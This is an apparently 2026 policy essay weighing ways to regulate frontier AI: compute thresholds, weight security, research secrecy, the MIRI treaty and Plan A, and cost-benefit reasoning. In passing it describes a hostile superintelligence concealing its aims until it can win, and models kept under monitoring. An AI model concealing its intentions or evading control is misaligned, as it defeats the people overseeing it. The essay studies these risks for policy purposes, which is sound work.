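A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law now uses the same number. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024).

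Regulators use compute because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. For language models, engineers often use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per word fragment × word fragments in the training text

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion weights to process each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

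The weakness of any fixed threshold is that methods improve. Suppose that developers need 10²⁶ FLOP today to give a model some dangerous ability, and that training becomes three times as efficient every year. After *t* years they need:

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

After two years, training a model with the same ability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and about a month later it takes fewer than 10²⁵. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would then not cover models that have the same ability but use only a tenth as many operations.

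| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered models up to 2023. The study estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take from about 17 months to almost four years.

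Progress is probably faster now, judging by the acceleration METR found in OpenAI's pretraining. That acceleration also reflects larger training runs, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency gains, but it suggests that a threefold gain is a cautious estimate.

Small groups may not benefit from improvements as quickly as large companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of several major improvements depends on the scale of the training run. Average progress at the frontier therefore may not show what someone with a few hundred chips can do.

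Decay also makes secret training easier. If 10²⁵ FLOP is enough two years from now, 1,000 H100s could finish the run in about four months, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could find a site that small.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator using a fixed threshold would have to inspect a growing number of models and would still miss dangerous ones trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

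An agency could lower the number every year and exempt models that pass safety tests. It would have to act quickly, but the usual American procedure for an important regulation can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). A White House office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90 days. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from most of these steps.

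### Theft, copying and publication of weights

A developer's model weights are easier to steal than a bomb's worth of plutonium. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit on a few portable drives, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send them abroad in about six hours.

Developers can restrict who handles a model's weights, encrypt them and limit how much data leaves the building. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. If copying a file the size of Kimi K3 took 20 years, the connection would be about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem. It could carry text for a few dozen users at once, so it might suit a research site but not a data centre that serves the public.

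Distillation gets around this security because it needs only a model's answers. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. A developer can look for accounts that ask unusually systematic questions, and can hide the model's detailed reasoning. But someone copying the model can spread the questions across many accounts, so that each may look like ordinary use.

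Compute thresholds don't catch distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. The developer still needs a good model to start with, and that model won't learn everything the stronger one can do. Distillation therefore helps weaker developers catch up, but it doesn't remove their need for chips.

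Publishing a model's weights removes most legal control over them as well as technical control. American export law generally doesn't apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a closed model in June 2026, but the same powers would probably not have worked against a model whose weights were already public.

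The sooner an equally capable open model appears, the less a rule on closed models can achieve. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Alexander expected open models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

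Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American law can't do much about them. Alexander points out that the US government could stop American companies from hosting these models, but that would achieve little. The Chinese government, he notes, could stop Chinese companies from releasing them. Companies might also stop releasing open models if training becomes much more expensive. The newest ones cost over $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on one might not want to give it away.

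### Secrecy for research

The fourth option is to control the knowledge. An American law modelled on the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons would make it a crime to publish certain training methods.

Such a law would probably deter most researchers, who want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. Scher guesses that a worldwide ban would reduce work on frontier methods to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to monitor.

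Enforcement would be much harder against people who weren't deterred. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half the improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so someone trying to build a frontier model would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But an AI system that can do research is much easier to copy and hide than a scientist.

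A research leak would also matter more than it does for nuclear weapons, because a leaked bomb design is useless without plutonium, while a leaked training method lets its readers use fewer chips. Controls on chips would therefore depend on keeping research secret, and each leak would weaken them.

In the United States, secrecy would also face a serious constitutional objection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as protected speech, but not weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program. The courts protected source code that people used to exchange ideas, but a federal appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code, the version a computer runs. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code because they are "instructions to a machine, not a human". *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent,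 and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

If research is speech, an order not to publish it is a "prior restraint", which American courts almost always reject. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence, but a court could reasonably doubt that one paper on training efficiency would cause such damage.

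Licensing the release of models is more likely to survive a court challenge. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it could accept a licensing system that had clear standards and prompt decisions, let applicants appeal to a judge, and required the government to justify any refusal. Mark and Scher also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and other subjects to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. They think a court would accept a similar argument about biological weapons more readily than one about loss of control.

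American law would allow controls on weights more easily than controls on papers. This is a problem for the people who most fear superintelligence, because better methods weaken every compute threshold by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### A treaty to halt progress

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Their 2025 draft agreement shows what the strictest version of these controls would involve. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safely, which might take decades.

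The agreement sets three main limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Governments would have 120 days to put every group of chips that together are more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their data centres, but inspectors would monitor the sites continuously. Countries in the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips to those outside it. If a country persisted in trying to build superintelligence, the others could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting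 the project.

The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so someone could hide a small training run. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, which is forbidden, would take the same chips two years.

Improving efficiency would soon make the 16-chip limit too high. If efficiency triples every year, the limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think these are necessary, because otherwise people could eventually train a dangerous model on home computers.

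Unlike most compute-based proposals, the draft has a clear answer to the problem of thresholds becoming less effective over time. It is much weaker against existing models, and acknowledges that it can't stop people from using weights that are already public. It is intended to prevent large modifications to those weights, but sixteen unregistered H100s could reach the 10²³ limit in about ten weeks.

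Events have also weakened one assumption made by Scher and colleagues, who wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research much just by running. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training new ones.

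They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose to build up to it in stages.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design in *AI 2040*, which it introduces as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario runs year by year to 2040, when superintelligence arrives, ten years later than it would have if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

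In Plan A, the two governments take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They use sales records, power consumption and other evidence to find existing chips. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. The chips go to registered data centres, where each country can send auditors to check the other's work. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time.

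Development continues within a limit on AI ability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once models are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The models stay in guarded data centres, and people and other AI systems monitor what they do.

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress until superintelligence is safe | Slow progress and use the time for safety research |
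| Limit on new models | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ceiling on ability that rises over time |
| Research on methods | Restricted or forbidden | Companies must publish it |
| New open-weight models | Only below the training limit | None from large companies after 2030 |

The two plans treat research in opposite ways. Plan A requires companies to publish their methods so that no company or country can gain a secret lead and any company with enough computing power can build a comparable model. Openness would also help the people who check for danger. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes preparing a report on frontier risks by questioning AI companies. The companies could not be asked to describe their training in detail, so there was no room to discover problems that nobody had thought of.

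Publishing everything also helps anyone with hidden chips. Plan A accepts this partly because it doesn't expect the agreement to last forever. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran didn't last long. A plan that needs about ten years is easier to sustain than one that may need several decades.

The other danger is the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion of the plan, adds that such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. The argument is reasonable if progress depends mainly on chips, but if someone discovers a far more efficient method, that disadvantage could disappear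 in a few years, since threefold gains each year for three years multiply to 27.

The inspection technology isn't ready, and the plan's supporters think preparing it would take one or two years. One attempt at a design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is a working draft that asks experts to point out its mistakes. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years.

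Even good monitoring might produce ambiguous evidence. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which each side knows that the other can detect a missile launch. A violation of an AI agreement might be visible only to experts who disagree about what they have found. This is a good reason not to rely on threats of retaliation. A count of chips is harder to dispute, so an agreement would be more stable if its rules were based on hardware as much as possible.

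### Mass surveillance and home computers

Critics of Plan A say that chip tracking would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They also worry that governments would have to control home computers, because these can also train AI.

Alexander replies that the plan resembles the way the United States regulates controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make them must register and accept inspections. Pharmacies must register, protect their stock from theft and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and few people call the system a dictatorship. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because they come from fewer factories and bigger companies. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about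 averagely regulated to among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries.

The comparison works well for factories and data centres but is less reassuring about individuals, because a prescription database records what private people buy. Plan A has no equivalent for ordinary users of AI. Alexander says the plan would even stop companies from keeping records of conversations with consumer AI systems, which some companies now monitor for signs of violence.

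The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That means hundreds of millions of devices, and even a powerful government couldn't use so many in secret. Ordinary devices also have too little memory and connections too slow to train such a model. The largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

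But the estimate applies to today's methods. If efficiency triples every year, a model of the same ability would need only about 0.6% to 1.1% of those devices after two years. People will also own more powerful devices. Plan A suggests acting if the production of consumer hardware looks likely to roughly double from its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s on present trends. Without requiring licences for laptops, governments could then cap production and let companies trade permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

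Alexander accepts that the ban on new open-weight models restricts freedom. To compensate, Plan A would require companies to publish their methods and would spread computing power among several countries. Alexander warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the rest of the plan. The ban wouldn't require searching people's computers, because it applies to the companies that train the models and not to existing copies.

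The charge of surveillance fits the MIRI agreement much better. To enforce its limits on research, governments might interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in companies. Scher's list of 28 possible measures also includes sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and checks on what people ask AI models to do. Scher notes that some of these might prove undesirable on closer inspection, and that the reliability of lie detectors is unproven.

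Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to come soon. Anyone who expects it in 2060, or never, would be accepting having research monitored for decades to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen.

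## How a judgement of danger becomes a level of strictness

Two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still want very different laws. One may think a ban would work, while the other expects it to fail or to do more harm than it prevents. The right level of strictness also depends on how much danger a rule would remove, how much harm and expense it would cause, and how much a milder rule would achieve.

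### The expected-cost rule

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and pollution routinely make such choices by comparing costs with expected benefits. A measure is worth having if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

- *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster without the measure
- *r* is the share of that chance the measure removes
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens
- *C* is the yearly cost of the measure, including the useful things people can no longer do.

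Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this rule to American counter-terrorism, on which yearly spending rose by about $75 billion after September 11, 2001. They assumed, generously, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. Even then, it was worth spending only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 167 attacks a year that each did $1 billion in damage, or exploded a nuclear bomb in a city about once every 30 years. They concluded that the increase was excessive.

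The numbers in this AI example are only illustrative. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a strict rule, such as state control of chips, would remove 30% of the risk and cost $300 billion a year. The rule would break even when *p* is $300 billion ÷ (0.3 × $100 trillion), or 1% a year.

If a light rule, such as compulsory testing, removes 10% of the risk for $1 billion, the strict rule should be judged on the further 20% of the risk it removes for another $299 billion. Its break-even chance then rises to about 1.5%.

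| Yearly chance of disaster | Net benefit of the light rule | Net benefit of the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9 billion | −$270 billion |
| 1% | $99 billion | 0 |
| 1.5% | $149 billion | $150 billion |
| 3% | $299 billion | $600 billion |

If the disaster would cost only $50 billion, the strict rule isn't worth having even when *p* is 1, meaning the disaster is certain every year, because the rule would cost $300 billion and prevent $15 billion of damage. The light rule would still be worth having if the yearly chance were above 20%. With these figures, the strict rule can't pay for itself against any disaster that costs less than $1 trillion, which is far more than any cyberattack has cost so far.

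A government could apply the same test at each of the five levels of strictness and stop when the next step costs more than its added benefit is worth. Later steps usually look worse because cheap, effective measures tend to come first. Mueller and Stewart give the example of a road authority, which puts up warning signs on a dangerous bend before it rebuilds the highway.

People who are very worried about AI sometimes focus on *p* and *L* and overlook *r*. If foreign developers would soon publish an equally dangerous model, a national ban might remove 3% of the risk instead of 30%. The strict rule's break-even chance would then be 10% a year, even before comparing it with the light rule.

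### When nobody knows the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a useful probability needs a basis, such as an insurer's records of past car accidents or a poker player's knowledge of the deck. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that analysts can't list all the events they should worry about, and proposes that they systematically construct scenarios of harm as part of assessing the risk.

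Break-even analysis partly answers this objection, because it doesn't require an estimate of *p*. A government can use it to work out how high *p* would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile. A government that doesn't regulate AI because nobody knows the risk is still acting as if the risk were below that break-even point.

Disagreement among forecasters is harder to deal with. Suppose three equally credible people put the yearly chance of the $100 trillion disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The median, 0.1%, is far too low to justify the strict rule, but the average, 1.7%, is high enough. The expected-cost rule uses the average, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the most pessimistic forecaster deserves as much weight as the others. A survey that reports only the median doesn't show how much that forecaster affects the result.

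### Extinction and irreversible losses

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to human extinction. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies:

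*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of the spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of its income.

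In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of national income a year to make AI safer was justified, even without counting future generations. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion. But nobody has measured *η*, and the spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones also did not consider bans on AI. An earlier paper by Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, so a ban could shorten lives as well as cost money.

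Extinction also makes the expected-cost rule very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80,000 trillion. The illustrative strict rule would then break even if the chance of extinction were one in 80,000 a year, which no forecaster can reliably distinguish from one in 8 million. If *L* also includes everyone who might ever be born, the expected-cost rule would justify almost any measure, however oppressive.

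An opponent can use the same trick by arguing that a ban on AI might stop scientists from finding the cure for a future plague. Even a tiny chance of that is also an enormous expected loss. Mueller and Stewart quote Bruce Schneier, who complains that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite.

A loss that can't be reversed can justify waiting even when the expected-cost rule favours going ahead. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $20 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage. Publishing now is worth $10 billion on average. Suppose also that six months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but would reduce the benefits to $18 billion. Waiting is then worth $16.2 billion on average, because there is a 90% chance that the model is safe and the developer can publish it. Waiting has this advantage because the developer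 can still publish later but can't take the weights back once they are published. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would just lose $2 billion in benefits.

### Harms and freedoms without a price

Some people refuse to weigh certain harms against any benefit. The law bans CSAM without assessing the harms and benefits of each image, and many people would say that no profit justifies risking everyone's lives.

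Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection to strict regulation. They argue that a liberal state should not justify restricting people's freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating that principle. They prefer policies that people with very different views of AI can accept.

But leaving AI companies alone also imposes a controversial belief on people who reject it. Someone who reasonably fears a laboratory's next model has to live with a risk they never agreed to. The principle is a good reason to demand a public justification for strict rules, but it doesn't settle which side should have to accept the other's judgement.

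### Marginal risk

Harm that would happen without a technology is not a reason for a new rule on it. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds to what people can already do with existing tools. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied this idea to open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if that risk was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that were already public.

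Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 0.10% with search engines alone, 0.15% once closed models exist, and 0.16% with the open models already available. A new open model would raise it to 0.20%. The new model's marginal risk is 0.04 percentage points, so banning it could remove at most a fifth of the total risk.

This reasoning stops a government from blaming a model for dangers it didn't create. But a government can also use it to justify a long series of releases, each of which adds only a little risk. Ten more releases that each added 0.04 points would raise the yearly chance from 0.16% to 0.56%. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. A ceiling on the total risk would be safer, although it would seem unfair to whichever company reached it first.

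The agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones, and it recommended monitoring. It also thought that no existing model helped with biological weapons more than the internet did. Later trials have made that finding out of date, at least for written plans. Its warning that a model's danger might be proven only after its release is still relevant.

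### Acting before there is proof

A precautionary rule restricts something before anyone has proved that it does serious harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They point to tobacco, where researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966.

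Tobacco regulation is a good precedent for acting on incomplete evidence, but a weaker one for acting against a harm that nobody has observed, because smokers were already dying while the industry asked for more research. So it supports early rules on hacking, where models have already broken into real companies, better than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution can be justified. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure:

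- acts on predicted harm instead of demonstrated harm
- restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

The June export-control order against Anthropic seems to have had all three features, while a law requiring companies to report accidents has hardly any. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of strict rules to say where they would stop, since people tend to demand tighter controls when the existing ones don't fully work.

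Mild rules can also provide some of the missing evidence. If a $1 billion testing programme shows that the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% rather than 2%, the public is spared a $300 billion rule it doesn't need. If the chance turns out to be 3%, the government has a much better case for the expensive rule. This is a strong argument for starting with disclosure and testing, unless the disaster could happen before the results arrive.

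### Waiting for a small disaster

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a political argument for waiting. Alexander observes that the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but supports drastic action after one, as it did after September 11. Campaigners who demand early bans use up their influence and usually lose, so Alexander thinks they should save their influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

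AI takeover is such a danger, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Alexander thinks the misuse of open-weight models is different, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. At first, that might mean an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects governments to panic and ban open weights as soon as that happens.

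Alexander also identifies the argument's main weakness. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack that serves as a warning while the models are only slightly dangerous. If attempts come once every five years on average, and models take two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of no attempt during those two years is about 67%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, but even at one a year the chance is about 14%, which is high when the result could be a pandemic. However, Alexander thinks AI-assisted hacking would alarm governments anyway.

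A ban after the first attack would also leave the attacker's model in circulation, along with any better models that developers published while investigators worked out what had happened.

Governments also don't always respond well to warnings. The Option Space, a newsletter, compared several disasters and found that they led to international agreements mainly when institutions and solutions already existed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty because the harm stayed inside the United States. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, and countries agreed on two treaties within five months because the IAEA could bring them together and draft the text. Scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to phase out the responsible chemicals two years later. By then, the United Nations had done preparatory work and the chemical company DuPont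 had developed profitable substitutes.

An AI disaster could be harder to learn from. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a mid-2026 analysis, points out that scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and that governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Investigators might never establish that AI helped create a pathogen. Even if they did, people might demand more AI to develop vaccines. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that any disaster people survive would probably involve a system much weaker than superintelligence, so it might not lead them to regulate superintelligence.

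In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a relatively easy warning to handle, because software companies could start fixing flaws within weeks, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. They also fear that unprepared governments will overreact. The June order against Anthropic came less than two weeks after the White House chose a voluntary testing process.

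*Warning Shots*, a post from August 2026, is more hopeful, arguing that concern about AI has grown quickly this year without a catastrophe, partly because of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. If so, acting early may use up less influence than Alexander assumes. In any case, Alexander's advice is for campaigners with limited influence, and it gives no reason for a government that can already act to wait for someone to die.

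### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

They regard nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on one barrier. If somebody leaks the weights, or a new method makes training cheap, a society that trusted the barrier has little else to protect it. Restricting AI to a few suppliers also lets one flaw affect everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Resilience relies on many separate defences, such as screening DNA orders, paying people who report software flaws, and helping hospitals secure their networks. These defences are useful against an attacker with any model or none.

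Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on the history of computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later eased the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became important to defenders.

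Those older tools are an imperfect precedent because, unlike the models of 2026, they couldn't plan and carry out a whole intrusion. Resilience also requires governments to do a lot of ordinary work well, including passing laws, funding hospitals and coordinating agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this. Software maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that AI has already found.

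The approach in *AI as Normal Technology* is least convincing for loss of control. The paper recommends encouraging open models and competition, but concedes that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. It proposes proceeding cautiously and changing course if AI develops differently than expected. That works only if the signs appear early enough and somebody can still restrict the models, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

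*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controlling what AI can do, which seems right. Under the expected-cost rule, if better hospitals and faster vaccines halved the illustrative disaster's loss to $50 trillion, the strict rule's break-even chance would double from 1% to 2%. Good defences therefore weaken the case for strict control, but only for the disasters they defend against.

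In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a middle position. The cost of matching any given AI ability keeps falling, which Toner compares to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

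Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading, but supports delaying its spread. The delay gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner doesn't extend this argument to AI takeover, and warns that the buffer could be too short if progress is very fast.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* similarly favours a lag of a year or two between the best models and open ones. If open models were about to catch up, developers would have to let defenders use a new model before publishing its weights. Open models are already closer than that in hacking ability, so maintaining that lag would now require restricting developers, including Chinese ones.

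Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, so they are closer to Toner than the word "resilience" suggests. But even a temporary delay needs a law that can stop a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Supporters of a buffer have to give up an unconditional right to publish, even if they reject a permanent ban.

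### Concentrated power and other dangers of strict control

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard warns that strict licensing could create a greater danger than the one it prevents. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model cannot be misused, so a regulator that demanded this guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside a few companies and governments would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have enormous power over everyone else, including the officials meant to regulate them.

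Others would then try to steal the model or take over the licensing board. Howard thinks the arrangement could be almost impossible to undo, because those who benefited would control the technology. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead, for example by requiring safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

This is a serious harm, and estimates of *C* that count only money leave it out. But power is already concentrated without licensing, since few companies can afford to train frontier models, and people who download open weights still need the chips to run a million copies. And if AI is powerful enough for a monopoly to threaten society, giving everyone the full model also gives it to people who want to kill. Howard replies that defenders greatly outnumber attackers. That is more reassuring for software, where one fix can protect millions of users, than for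 a pandemic that one group could start.

Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face breach is a counterexample. It began in an internal test, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

Regulators can design rules that reduce the concentration of power, as Plan A is meant to do. Clear standards, appeals to a court and an expiry date would also help, though people would still have reason to try to capture any board that decides who may build the most powerful technology.

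Drastic measures can also increase danger. After September 11, longer queues at American airports led some travellers to drive instead, and Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that an AI company that expects a crackdown may hide a dangerous discovery from the government. Enforcing a worldwide ban might mean bombing another country's data centres and starting a war. A government that controlled the world's computing could use that control to stay in power permanently.

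The expected-cost rule can include these dangers if another term is added:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*

Here *q* is the yearly chance that the rule itself causes a disaster, and *M* is the loss from that disaster. If *p* is 2%, the illustrative strict rule prevents $600 billion of expected damage a year and costs $300 billion. If the rule also creates a 0.3% yearly chance of a war costing $100 trillion, its expected cost rises by $300 billion a year, which cancels the net benefit.

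Supporters of strict control can answer that an unregulated race is dangerous too. The United States or China might attack the other's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence first. So *q* should include only the danger that a rule adds, and an agreement that both countries trusted could make *q* negative by making the race less dangerous. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban that one side tries to impose by force, and much weaker against domestic licensing with a right of appeal.

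## What governments and legislators have done and proposed

The strictest action the US government has taken against an AI model is the export-control order of June 12, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

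### The June order against Anthropic

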